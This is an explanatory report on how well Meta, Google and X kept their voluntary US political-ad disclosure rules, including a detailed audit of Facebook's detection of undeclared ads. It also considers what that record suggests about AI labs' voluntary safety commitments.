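# Did voluntary political-ad policies at Meta, Google and X work, and what does that imply for AI lab safety commitments?

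## What the platforms promised and how the rules work

In 2018, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), Google and Twitter (now X) introduced special rules for political advertising in the United States. Advertisers had to verify their identity, most political ads had to show who had paid for them, and the companies began to keep the ads in public archives. No federal law required the platforms to do this. They later added limits on targeting, pauses around elections and, in Twitter's case, a ban on political ads that lasted until 2023. Outside researchers have measured how well the companies kept and enforced these rules, so there is a long record of how large technology companies treat promises they are free to drop. This record is relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar promises about safety.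 This report uses "voluntary commitment" to mean a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep.

### Why the rules appeared in 2018

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that it had probably sold ads to a Russian operation. Its chief security officer at the time put the spending at about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017, for roughly 3,000 ads from some 470 fake accounts and pages (Stamos, 2017). Most of the ads pushed divisive messages about race, immigration, gun rights and LGBT issues without mentioning the presidential election, voting or a candidate.

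Digital political advertising in the US came to only $1.4 billion in 2016, according to figures in Kurek, Harper and colleagues' *Political Advertising on Social Media in the 2024 U.S. Election* (2024). Congress was alarmed that nobody who saw the ads could tell who had bought them. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) explains that US broadcasters must keep public files on who buys political airtime and at what price. Online platforms had no such duty, and Facebook had worked to keep it that way. Quartz reported that in 2011 Facebook argued to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that its ads should be exempt from disclaimers, as buttons and bumper stickers were.

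Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act on 19 October 2017 to close the gap. According to a summary from Warner's office, the bill would require any platform with at least 50 million monthly visitors to keep a public file of the election ads bought by anyone spending more than $500 in total. The file would hold a copy of each ad, a description of the audience it targeted, the number of views, the dates, the price and the buyer's contact details. Platforms would also have to make "all reasonable efforts" to keep foreign buyers out.

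Accounts of Facebook's attitude to the bill differ. Congressional aides told Quartz in March 2018 that the company's lobbyists were trying to stop it, arguing that Facebook was already "voluntarily complying" with most of it. *Facebook 'moving ahead' with ad regulation before scheduled Congressional testimony this week* (Blue, 2018) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly endorsed the bill on 6 April. Four days later he told senators, "We support the Honest Ads Act. We're implementing it" (The Washington Times, 2018). Twitter endorsed the bill the same day, according to *Twitter backs bill to make political ads online more transparent* (Associated Press, 2018). Facebook's new rules took effect on 24 May 2018. Twitter's archive starts on that date too, and Google's followed in the summer.

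Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that platforms built their ad libraries "in an attempt to stave off regulation". Facebook's *Russian Ads Released by Congress* (2018) presents the archive, the identity checks and the labels as a response to the Russian ads. The lobbying claim rests on unnamed aides and an advocate of the bill, so it deserves some caution, but the two accounts hardly conflict, since a company can want to keep foreign buyers out and also prefer to write the rules itself. The bill got no further than a hearing, and LegiScan's *Honest Ads Act* (2017) entry records that it "died in chamber". Its sponsors tried again in later sessions, but by September 2024, as Kurek and colleagues note, federal legislators had still not agreed on an approach. So the platforms' own rules came to govern most US political ads online, and whoever ran each company could change them.

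### How Meta's procedure works

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* policy covers any ad about an election, referendum or ballot initiative, such as a small Ohio group's Facebook ad urging people to vote for a city recycling measure.

To get authorisation, which the group needs first, someone who runs its page must submit an identity document and confirm a US location. Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, went through this process in 2018, and Facebook approved their identity card in about five minutes. Facebook also mailed a card to the advertiser's address. The advertiser had 30 days to respond and could run political ads in the meantime.

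The disclaimer is the "Paid for by" line at the top of the ad. It was a weakness in the original design because Facebook checked the advertiser's identity but not what the disclaimer said. A verified advertiser could type in any name, and a Vice News reporter posted ads that appeared to come from US senators. Harbath and Schiff (2019), in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US*, acknowledged that advertisers had attempted misleading disclaimers and announced a stricter check. An organisation could now supply a tax number, an FEC number or a government web domain to earn the label "Confirmed Organization". Groups without any of these could give a phone number, postal address, email and matching website, or run ads under the legal name of the page's administrator. Facebook had planned to pause the ads of advertisers who failed to comply by mid-October 2019, but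 it moved the deadline to 7 November after hearing from advertisers.

Advertisers need authorisation only once, but they have to declare each political ad, and much of the system depends on those declarations. To declare an ad, they have to decide that it is political, select the special category for such ads and attach the disclaimer. An ad marked this way is declared, and a political ad without the mark is undeclared, whether the advertiser was hiding something or had misread the rules.

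*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) describes the two chances Meta then has to catch an undeclared ad. Meta first reviews ads before they run, mainly with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers. Ads that fail this review never run or enter the archive, so outsiders cannot count them. If an ad passes, automated systems or a user's report can still flag it while it is running. Meta then stops the ad and archives it with a notice that it ran without a disclaimer, but people have already seen it and the public will never learn who paid for it.

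The consequences for the advertiser are less definite. In *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, the post that launched the system, Leathern (2018) said that Facebook would bar offenders from political advertising until they completed the authorisation process. For an advertiser who had skipped authorisation, this only repeated the original requirement. Meta may also restrict or disable a page. Removing a single ad is ad-level enforcement, which can be quick and still leave the advertiser free to buy another. Restricting the account or page that keeps buying such ads is advertiser-level enforcement.

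The last step is the Ad Library, Meta's public archive. It keeps declared political ads, and undeclared ones that Meta caught late, for seven years. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook chose seven years to cover a senator's six-year term. For each ad, the library gives ranges for spending and views, and breaks down the viewers by age, gender and location. Ads that Meta regards as non-political are visible only while they run, so a political ad that Meta misses disappears from the library when it ends, along with the public evidence that Meta missed it.

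Meta does not require authorisation from approved news publishers, and it exempts ads that touch on a social issue mainly to sell a product. When Le Pochat and colleagues wrote, the full rules were mandatory in about 60 countries, and about 60 more had rules for election and political ads but not for social issues. Elsewhere, Meta only encouraged advertisers to declare such ads. Since 2020 it has refused new political ads in the last week before US general and midterm elections, and advertisers must now disclose realistic AI-generated depictions of people or events. From June 2026 Meta also uses automated detection to find and label AI-generated media in these ads.

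### Google's rules

Google has the same basic requirements but relies less on what the advertiser types. Only verified advertisers may run US election ads. From the start, Google checked an FEC or tax number for each sponsor in its archive, a check that Facebook added as an option a year later. According to Google's *Political content* policy, Google generates the "Paid for by" line from the verification data for most ad formats, which makes it harder for advertisers to invent a name. In India and Israel, Google treats every ad from the verified account of a party, candidate or sitting member as an election ad, so nobody has to judge those ads one by one.

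The larger difference is in how finely a campaign can choose who sees an ad. In November 2019, a few weeks after Twitter announced its ban, Google said it would limit election ad targeting to a few categories such as age, gender and general location, according to Axios' *Google changes to political ad policy to limit targeting* (2019). Campaigns could no longer target ads by public voter records or political leaning, but they can still place them by context, for instance next to pages on a given topic. Facebook did not impose similar limits at the time. During the 2020 election, campaigns could upload lists of named individuals to Facebook and have it find "look-alike" audiences of similar people. In 2022, Meta removed some of its detailed targeting options for political ads.

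Google can enforce a limit on targeting more easily than a duty to declare election ads, because it controls the tool advertisers use to choose their audience. But it can only apply the limit to ads it knows are election ads, so undeclared ads that it fails to detect also avoid the limit.

Google's archive, now part of its Ads Transparency Center, has collected US election ads since 2018. It began as a searchable web page and a database that researchers could download and query. Google takes no election ads in some places, including Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. Both Google and Meta now refuse nearly all political ads in the European Union.

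### Twitter's ban and X's return

Within about five years, Twitter disclosed political ads, banned them, and then allowed them again with disclosure. Its 2018 archive was more precise than Facebook's or Google's because it gave exact figures for spending and views instead of ranges. But Edelson and colleagues found that some federal candidates' ads were missing from it, and judged that Twitter was not enforcing its policy well.

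On 30 October 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that the company would stop accepting political ads worldwide. The ban took effect on 22 November. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023 the company loosened its rules for ads about causes, and in August 2023, by then renamed X, it allowed US candidates and parties to advertise again.

The political-ad rules X brought back required less than the ones Twitter had dropped. X's *Political Ads Disclosure* page offers a downloadable file of US political campaigning ads, which X promises to update every two business days. A separate download holds the old archive, from 24 May 2018 to 22 November 2019. X verifies the identity of political advertisers. But of the five companies that Kurek and colleagues found accepting US political ads in 2024, only X did not require a "Paid for by" line, and the researchers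 could not establish why.

### What counts as political

Each company enforces its rules on the ads that it has itself defined as political, and the definitions are far apart.

| Company and period | What counts as a political ad in the US |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Ads by, for or about candidates, parties and political action committees; ads about elections and ballot measures; ads about national legislative issues |
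| Meta, now | Much the same, plus political figures and any "social issue" on Meta's list |
| Google, 2018 | Ads that feature a federal candidate or officeholder |
| Google, from November 2019 | Also state candidates and officeholders, federal and state parties, and state ballot measures |
| Twitter, 2018 | At first only ads from federal candidates; later any ad that refers to an election or candidate, or advocates on a national legislative issue |
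| Twitter, during the ban | Ads that refer to candidates, parties, officials, elections, ballot measures, legislation or court rulings |
| X, now | "US Political Campaigning ads" |

The Ohio group's ad falls under Meta's rules but not under Google's main US definition, which extends no further than state-level ballot measures. Facebook treats an ad that defends gun rights without naming a politician or a ballot measure as political, while Google treats it as ordinary advertising. Most of the Russian ads from 2015 to 2017 seem to have been issue ads of this kind, so Google's definition probably leaves out most of the material that prompted the rules.

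A policy that covers social issues requires someone to decide what counts as one. Meta defines them as sensitive topics that are "heavily debated", may influence an election or relate to legislation. In 2024 its US list had eight headings, including crime, health and immigration. Harbath and Schiff give the example of recycling, where an ad that only encourages people to recycle is exempt but one that argues for recycling legislation is not. Many ads are harder to classify. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that Meta's vague rules left advocates of abortion pills unsure what they could post. Comparisons between the companies are therefore unreliable. Google may make fewer mistakes than Meta simply because the ads it has promised to identify are easier to recognise.

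### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a platform detects undeclared political ads. Precision is the share of flagged ads that are actually political. Recall is the share of undeclared political ads that the platform flags.

Suppose a platform checks ten ads that weren't declared as political, four of which are. It flags two of those four, plus an ad for a reusable water bottle. Precision is 67%, because two of the three flagged ads are political. Recall is 50%, because the platform flagged two of the four political ads. The water bottle ad is a wrongly flagged ad (a false positive), and the two political ads the platform didn't flag are missed ads (false negatives).

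Neither figure means much alone. If the platform flagged all ten ads, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 40%. If it flagged only the most obvious political ad, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. Recall is also harder for outsiders to measure, because they need to find the political ads that the platform missed.

If advertisers declare 96 of 100 political ads and the platform detects two of the other four, 98 are marked as political. The company can truthfully say that it identifies 98% of the political ads on its service, even though its detection misses half of the undeclared ads it is meant to find. This distinction matters when reading any audit, including that of Le Pochat and colleagues, who put Facebook's precision at 0.45 and its recall at 0.22 for undeclared ads that had already passed the first review.

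### Five meanings of "it worked"

People who disagree about whether these policies worked are often answering different questions. At least five need separating:

- Did the company do what it announced? Facebook promised in 2018 to archive ads for seven years. By its own account, the first ones were due to leave the library on 24 May 2025, which is what the promise implied.
- Did advertisers comply? They may declare nearly everything because the rule is clear and declaring is cheap, even where the platform is bad at catching those who don't.
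- Was enforcement accurate? This is the matter of precision and recall.
- Did enforcement deter offenders? A platform could find every undeclared ad within a day, and the same pages could go on buying more if removal cost them nothing.
- Did the rule last? Twitter's ban stood for three years and nine months, and ended under an owner who had not made the promise.

A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. The promise of a seven-year archive has been kept, but storage is largely within a company's control. Accuracy and deterrence require continued spending and depend on what other people do to get around the rule.

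### The promises of the AI labs

The AI commitments are more recent, and some of the signatories are the same. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies went further, including Google, Meta and xAI, which Musk founded. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds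 set in advance. Three labs already had such frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from the week before the summit. Each of the three labs chose the capabilities, thresholds and tests in its own framework.

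## Four views of what the record shows

Some people who have studied the political-ad rules consider them a real gain because they let outsiders see into a market that had been mostly hidden. Others conclude that self-regulation failed. Several policy researchers say that voluntary rules work only to the extent that outsiders can check compliance and someone can punish breaches. A fourth view, compatible with any of these, is that the record has little bearing on AI labs. Most writers who do extend their conclusions to AI argue from social media in general, so their reasoning about AI tends to be looser than their judgements about the ads.

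### The rules were a real gain

Meta makes this case itself. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it wrote that it had gone "well beyond what is required by law" and that since 2018 it had offered more transparency than any other platform, "on or offline". The comparison with offline media has some merit, since the Ad Library shows the ad itself and who saw it, as well as the kind of buyer details that broadcasters have to file. By February 2026 the library had more than 18 million US entries, according to Meta (2026), and no federal law required the company to publish any of them.

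Meta has answered critics of its enforcement similarly. In December 2021 a spokesperson told NPR that the vast majority of the political ads in the Facebook audit carried the right disclosure and label (Michigan Public, 2021). This count includes ads that advertisers declared on their own, but it is a reasonable measure if the aim is to show voters who paid for the ads they see.

Edelson and colleagues provide independent support. In 2018 they used the three archives for what they believed was the first large-scale analysis of online political advertising in the US, collecting over 1.3 million ads from more than 24,000 sponsors. They found media companies that seemed to exist only to build deceptive online communities around political messages, and corporate "astroturfers", businesses that pass off their lobbying as a grassroots movement. So the archives exposed some advertisers who were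 hiding their purposes. The researchers had many complaints about the archives' design, and some led to changes. When they told Twitter that it had left out four accounts, Twitter added them, but not the ads those accounts had already run.

*How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, which Who Targets Me published in response to Meta's withdrawal, argues that the system is better than a ban. The group has tracked political ads for most of a decade. Meta can easily ban ads from mainstream parties and candidates because it already has a list of verified political advertisers. The remaining political ads come from new accounts that break the rule, by accident or on purpose, and these ads now run without verification or archiving. A ban therefore removes advertisers who follow the rules and gives those who don't a larger share of the audience. It also affects charities, which use the ads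 to raise money and came under the system in 2018 because Meta deliberately defined political ads broadly.

Who Targets Me accepts that no platform will sort ads perfectly. Meta's systems wrongly flag ads as political when they come from solar panel installers, or from musicians and authors, who resemble politicians because they advertise under their own names. The group wants regulators to tolerate a proportion of wrongly flagged ads and missed political ads, as long as the platform verifies most political ads and makes them transparent. This argument supports the system Meta built, but not Meta's decision to abandon it. The group calls Meta's conduct over the EU law "slippery and cowardly" and wants the law to set common standards for verification and transparency.

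It is hard to deny that the political-ad archives are a real gain over 2016, when the platforms had none. They are less convincing as evidence that the companies did what they promised, because honest advertisers would fill an archive even if the company enforced its rules carelessly.

On this view, AI labs' imperfect promises are worth having and can improve. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the 2023 commitments, several people called the commitments a good first step. Companies can adopt promises faster than legislators can pass laws, and policymakers can see a measure tried before they write a rule. For example, the platforms built ad libraries in 2018, and the DSA later required the largest platforms to keep them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy analyst Peter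 Wildeford applauds the companies for taking their commitments seriously, but thinks the value of the commitments depends on how they fit into the wider efforts of industry and government.

The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) argues that social media companies learned from their mistakes and improved in areas such as content moderation and children's safety. It also argues that regulating AI too early would carry a massive economic cost and help China. But the ad libraries are weak evidence for leaving companies alone, because the platforms built them while Congress was considering a law.

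### Self-regulation failed

Edelson had credited the archives with real progress in 2019. She became much more critical after auditing Facebook's enforcement with Victor Le Pochat, a computer scientist at KU Leuven. In an article for the news network EURACTIV, republished by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), they wrote that "we can't trust those platforms to do a good job" of regulating political ads. They think Facebook's rules are good, but Facebook often failed to recognise political ads that advertisers hadn't declared, particularly outside the US.

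Poor detection undermines other promises too. Facebook paused political ads around the 2020 US election, and it has let users turn such ads off. Neither measure affects an ad that Facebook doesn't know is political. Edelson told NPR that many political advertisers stopped when Facebook announced the pause, but quite a few kept advertising and stopped declaring their ads. Those ads should have been easy for Facebook to spot. "The errors here aren't subtle," Edelson said in the Michigan Public report, blaming a lack of investment. That explanation is inferred from the results, and in the article that CEPA republished, Edelson and Le Pochat acknowledge that they have no specific knowledge of how Facebook's enforcement works.

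*No Embargo In Sight* (2024), an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics, is harsher. It describes a "systemic failure" by Meta to moderate political ads before the 2024 European elections. One of its main examples is a pro-Russian propaganda network that kept buying ads after researchers had exposed it. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told DIGIT that Meta had acknowledged the problem and pointed to its spending on safety, but had neglected to deal with the problem effectively. Marc Faddoul, the group's director, looked to the DSA to give the EU the tools to act.

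Even when Meta finds banned political ads, it may not stop the buyers from placing more. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Raul Arning examined Hungary's April 2026 election for Liberties, a European civil liberties group. Meta had already banned political ads in the EU. It deleted many that ran anyway, but pages and accounts that repeatedly broke the ban often kept their access to the advertising system. Arning argues that such a light penalty encourages rule-breaking. TikTok removes accounts and whole networks as well as single ads. This suggests that Meta could do more, though TikTok discloses too little for outsiders to judge how well its approach works.

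Linda Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, applied this reasoning to the AI labs three weeks after they made their White House commitments. Griffin, who leads public policy at Mozilla, called the commitments "nothing more than a handshake agreement" without penalties or a regulator. Griffin thought companies would very probably break it because they had spent decades ignoring rules they wrote for themselves. Hardly anyone could have tested the new commitments by then, so Griffin based the prediction on the record of earlier technologies.

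Others drew the same lesson. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on AI in May 2023 that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better this time, Axios (2023) reported. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says the history of unregulated social media applies directly to AI companies. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the labs had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without a lot of the follow-through. Edelson and Le Pochat made a similar complaint about Facebook, that it had good rules but enforced them badly.

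### Promises need outside checks and penalties

Edelson and Le Pochat end their article by calling for compulsory access to platform data for journalists, civil society and the public as well as academics. This brings them close to writers who see some use in voluntary rules and ask how to make them work.

Calabrese and Müller give the fullest answer in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*. Their report for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, discusses "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and recommendations that create no legal obligations. They think soft law is useful early on, when people have not yet agreed on what works and want to experiment, but is not enough once the risks are well understood, especially where elections are at stake. Most platforms depend on advertising revenue, and a code that leaves them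 wide discretion gives them no reason to change a business that suits them. Calabrese and Müller therefore want any voluntary code to come with clear standards and a means of enforcement.

They don't assume that a law will provide these things. Many authorities responsible for the DSA are understaffed, and the platforms' risk reports have lacked basic details. Investigations can also take so long that they work better as a remedy than as a deterrent, which is little use to voters once the election is over.

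In *Political Advertising in the 2024 European elections* (2024), Luise Quaritsch, a researcher at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, based a similar judgement on the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, the main online safeguard for the 2019 European elections. Quaritsch considers the code insufficient because the platforms mostly failed to carry out their commitments, and X left it in 2023. Quaritsch expected the EU's new laws to do better only if regulators enforced them strictly and platforms gave outsiders adequate data. At the time, researchers could search Meta's ad library only country by country, even for an EU-wide election. Quaritsch also foresaw that platforms might stop selling political ads to avoid the cost of compliance, as Google and Meta have since done.

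In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI-generated election content. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined what the companies had since reported doing. Google gave details, such as a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The center often could not verify such statements. The signatories had not agreed to report regularly or to use common measures, and they had given no outside body the chance to audit them. The center recommends that companies pay into a common fund for audits supervised by independent experts.

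Some people who work on AI safety also hold this position. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the world can't rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and will eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, credit the platforms with slowly improving their moderation, but warn AI companies against consulting outside experts for show. They recall that when Musk bought Twitter he announced a new council on content moderation, and two months later dissolved the existing one. They also praise Meta as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight, but both sit on the board that provides it, so their praise should carry less weight. The Twitter example is stronger evidence, because it shows how easily a company can abolish a voluntary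 check.

### AI labs may be a different case

A political-ad policy is largely a promise to police other people. Meta has to classify a constant stream of ads from strangers, some of whom are trying to deceive it, using a definition that even honest advertisers find hard to apply. A lab that promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is making a promise about its own conduct. It knows which models it is about to release, and no outsider is trying to hide one from it. One can therefore argue that Facebook's errors reflect the difficulty of classifying ads and are weak evidence about whether a lab will run a test it has promised.

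The incentives also differ. Political ads bring Meta little money, according to Who Targets Me, whereas a lab that finds a dangerous capability may have to hold back its main product. That could make the lab's promise harder to keep than Meta's, so the differences between the two industries aren't necessarily a reason for more optimism about AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to this position at the Senate hearing in May 2023. When Senator Klobuchar asked what the company would do about false information on polling places, Altman replied, "This is not social media. This is different," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He explained that people use ChatGPT on their own to produce text, which then spreads through other services, and that OpenAI can make the model refuse some requests. He also said OpenAI wouldn't have a business model based on advertising. However,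 he was not discussing political-ad policies or asking Congress to leave the labs alone, and he supported licensing for AI at the same hearing.

Part of Altman's answer counts against the distinction. He said that OpenAI monitors how people use its models so that it can detect someone generating misleading tweets in bulk. Finding that person among ordinary users is much the same problem as finding an undeclared political ad.

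*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Ruth Appel, 2024) compares generative AI with social media feature by feature. People usually use generative AI alone and for many purposes, while social media connects them to each other and is mainly for communication. But companies moderate content on both, and outsiders find it hard to see how either makes decisions. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the two differ mostly in degree. One difference is that AI is harder to check, because people can often see that a platform has removed a post but may not notice that a developer has trained a model to avoid a subject. Appel was writing about content moderation, so the comparison doesn't settle much about tests for dangerous capabilities or the protection of model weights.

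### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions:

- **Did the platforms catch political ads that advertisers had not declared?** An audit can count the errors, but it can't decide how many are acceptable. Who Targets Me would forgive a platform for mistakes as long as most political ads were verified and visible, while Edelson and Le Pochat think that weak enforcement makes good rules meaningless.
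- **Can outsiders find a company's mistakes in its ad library?** Edelson and colleagues uncovered deceptive advertisers in the archives. Arning could not tell whether political ads had run on YouTube during the Hungarian election, because Google's archive listed no breaches of its ban.
- **Do bans get rid of political ads?** Who Targets Me and Arning judge Meta's system very differently, but both think that a ban makes the remaining ads harder to trace.
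- **Did the companies keep enforcing their rules when it cost them something?** Meta puts its spending on safety and security at more than $30 billion over a decade, without saying how much of it went on political ads. Edelson suspects that too little did.
- **Do legal duties work better than promises?** Calabrese and Müller want binding rules for elections, and Meta blames binding rules for the end of its political advertising in the EU. Both could be right.
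- **Does the record carry over to AI labs?** The answer may vary from promise to promise. A lab that undertakes to catch misuse by its customers has taken on a job much like Meta's, but one that undertakes to test its own models has not.

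## Did the platforms catch political ads that were not declared?

Facebook caught only a small share of the undeclared political ads that got past its first review, and more than half of the US ads it flagged were not political. Researchers have reached similar results in different countries and with different methods. But in the largest audit, advertisers had declared about 96% of the political ads the researchers counted, so most political ads carried a "Paid for by" line despite Facebook's poor detection. There is little evidence on Google, and none of these audits tested X.

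### How the Facebook audit worked

Facebook's tool for automated searches of the Ad Library returned only ads already marked as political, so nobody could use it to find the ones Facebook had missed. But the library's website showed every ad that a page was running at the time. To capture these ads before they disappeared, Le Pochat and colleagues wrote software that copied them about once a day between July 2020 and February 2021. Fourteen days after an ad first appeared, the software checked whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

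The researchers followed pages in 71 countries that Facebook had listed as running at least one political ad. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. About 4.2 million of these were political according to the advertiser or Facebook.

To find out how often Facebook flagged ads correctly, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 US ads that it had flagged. They applied Facebook's definition of a political ad and tried to set aside their own views. They judged 65 political and 166 not political, and could not agree on the other 69. The mistakes included 73 ads for ordinary products and services, 24 related to COVID-19 and 18 about health. *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*, from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group behind the audit, includes an ad from a Ford dealership in Las Vegas inviting people to look at its new models.

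Edelson blamed crude keyword matching. In Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021), she said Facebook had flagged ads merely for mentioning vaccines or showing a person in a mask. The sample only partly supports her explanation, since the researchers traced just six of the 166 errors to a likely false match, such as a shop called "Mayors". They could not see why Facebook had flagged many of the commercial ads.

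To find missed ads, the researchers looked at pages that clearly belonged to political actors, because Facebook requires politicians and parties to declare every ad they run, whatever it is about. They identified these pages using election registers, lists of campaign committees and the category each page had chosen for itself, such as "Politician". If one of these pages ran an undeclared ad and Facebook did not flag it within 14 days, the researchers counted it as missed. This meant they did not have to judge the ads one by one, but they also left out any political ads that Facebook missed from charities, campaign groups and businesses.

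### Why 83% wrong and 96% declared are both correct

The audit's error rates come from three counts, all of ads that advertisers had not declared:

| What happened to the undeclared ad | Number of ads |
|---|---|
| Facebook flagged it, and it was political | 32,487 |
| Facebook flagged it, but it was not political | 40,191 |
| Facebook missed it, and it was political | 116,963 |
| Total | 189,641 |

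Facebook flagged 72,678 ads (the first two rows), of which 32,487 were undeclared political ads, a precision of 0.45. There were 149,450 undeclared political ads in total (the first and third rows), so its recall was 0.22. Facebook was wrong about 157,154 of the 189,641 ads (the second and third rows), or 83%.

The 83% covers only ads that Facebook or the researchers considered political. It leaves out about 29.5 million undeclared ads that Facebook did not flag and the researchers did not count as missed. If those were all ordinary ads, Facebook was right about more than 99% of the undeclared ads in the data. But almost any system would look accurate by that measure, because so few undeclared ads are political. By these counts, Facebook would have made slightly fewer mistakes if it had flagged nothing, because it flagged more ordinary ads than political ones.

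Le Pochat and colleagues also counted about 4.1 million declared ads. Adding the 149,450 undeclared ones gives roughly 4.25 million political ads, of which advertisers had declared a little over 96%. Some advertisers declare ads needlessly, but this hardly changes the result. Of 300 declared US ads the researchers read, only ten were clearly not political.

Meta used the larger total in its response to the audit. A spokesperson told NPR that the findings suggested potential issues with "less than 5 percent of all political ads", according to Michigan Public. The arithmetic is correct, since all 189,641 ads in the table, including the wrongly flagged ones, make up about 4.4% of the declared and undeclared ads together.

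The 96% reflects what a voter was likely to see, so it supports the view that the rules were a real gain. People who think self-regulation failed can point to the 83%, which measures how Facebook handled ads when the advertiser left the decision to it. The 83% is more useful for judging enforcement, because Facebook introduced the rules after a Russian operation had bought ads under false identities, and a buyer of that kind has every reason not to declare its ads.

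Still, Facebook may deserve some credit for the 96%. The company said it had rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the US between 1 March and election day in 2020 because the advertiser had not completed authorisation. Some of these advertisers presumably then got authorised, declared the ad and resubmitted it, so Facebook's first review would have helped raise the rate of declaration.

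### What the counts leave out

The table includes none of those 3.3 million rejections, so the recall of 0.22 covers only ads that Facebook had not already rejected. If a tenth of the rejections were separate, undeclared political ads, adding those 330,000 successes to the table would raise recall to about 0.76. The true effect could be much smaller, since advertisers may have submitted the same ad many times and Facebook may have rejected many non-political ads, but only Facebook has the records needed to check.

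Several other choices in the audit may make Facebook look better than it was. The 22% recall figure counts Facebook's correct flags on every kind of page, but counts its misses only on clearly political ones. On those pages, advertisers left 122,973 ads undeclared and Facebook caught 6,010 of them, or 4.9%. This is a better measure of detection because it counts catches and misses among the same advertisers.

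The precision figure is also generous. The 32,487 correct flags include a share of the ads that the three researchers could not agree on. Without those ads in the sample, precision would have been 28%. The researchers also applied the US error rate to the whole world, although Facebook knew American politics better than that of most other countries.

More fundamentally, the sample included only pages that had declared a political ad or had one flagged, so it missed advertisers who never declared anything and were never caught. The researchers also failed to capture about a quarter of the declared and flagged political ads in the countries where they could check, partly because Facebook's website would not load more than about 7,800 ads for any page. They regard their totals as minimums.

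The 14-day limit matters less. Facebook seems to have identified another 49,263 ads only after they had stopped running, so they entered the archive, but too late for the people who had seen them. When Facebook caught an ad while it was running, it usually took less than two days, but half of all political ads ran for less than three. By the study's estimate, people saw the flagged ads more than 2 billion times before Facebook removed them, and the missed ads at least 2.2 billion times. Political ads had around 100 billion views overall, so counting views gives much the same proportions as counting ads.

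The results show signs of improvement over time. Edelson and two colleagues had earlier studied the US archive for May 2018 to June 2019. They found that Facebook had caught 9.7% of the political ads there late, compared with 1.7% in the later audit. They also judged 79% of the flagged ads to be non-political, compared with 55% in the later audit. The fall in late catches could mean that advertisers declared more ads or that Facebook detected fewer undeclared ones. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, and Edelson told NPR that Facebook's handling of political ads had become "somewhat better".

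### Large differences between countries

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* reports that Facebook missed 45% of the ads from obviously political pages in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina, but only 0.85% in the US. These percentages are shares of all the ads the pages ran, including the declared ones, so a country's figure is low if its politicians declare nearly everything. The audit's counts do not support the conclusion that Facebook's detection worked far better in the US.

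On a broader list of US political pages, advertisers left 11,356 ads undeclared and Facebook caught 416 of them, or 3.7%, slightly worse than the 4.9% it caught worldwide. The low US figure therefore comes mainly from advertisers declaring their ads. Facebook may have encouraged them to do so with clearer instructions or a stricter first review, but once an undeclared ad was running, Facebook was no more likely to catch it in the US than elsewhere.

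Timing may explain part of the gap. Facebook had published reports on political advertisers in the US since May 2018, but it began publishing them in Malaysia and North Macedonia only in August 2020, during the audit, so politicians there had less time to get used to the rules. Timing is a weaker explanation in Argentina, where the reports began in September 2019.

Edelson attributes the differences to spending. She told NPR that Facebook could not detect political ads in Malaysia, Macedonia or Argentina if it had not spent the money needed to understand their politics. The paper is less definite, and notes that nearby elections, the reach of ads and the importance of particular pages could also affect the rates.

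Facebook could have caught some undeclared ads without any understanding of politics, by matching tax numbers. Brazil's electoral court publishes those of registered candidates and parties, and the ones who advertised had given Facebook the same numbers. Yet Facebook missed 7,607 ads from these advertisers, 1.57% of their total. In the US it missed at most 0.17% of the ads from campaigns and committees on federal lists, but the rate was higher when the researchers added local politicians. Facebook seems to have watched the largest and best-known campaigns most closely.

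### Searching ads from every kind of advertiser

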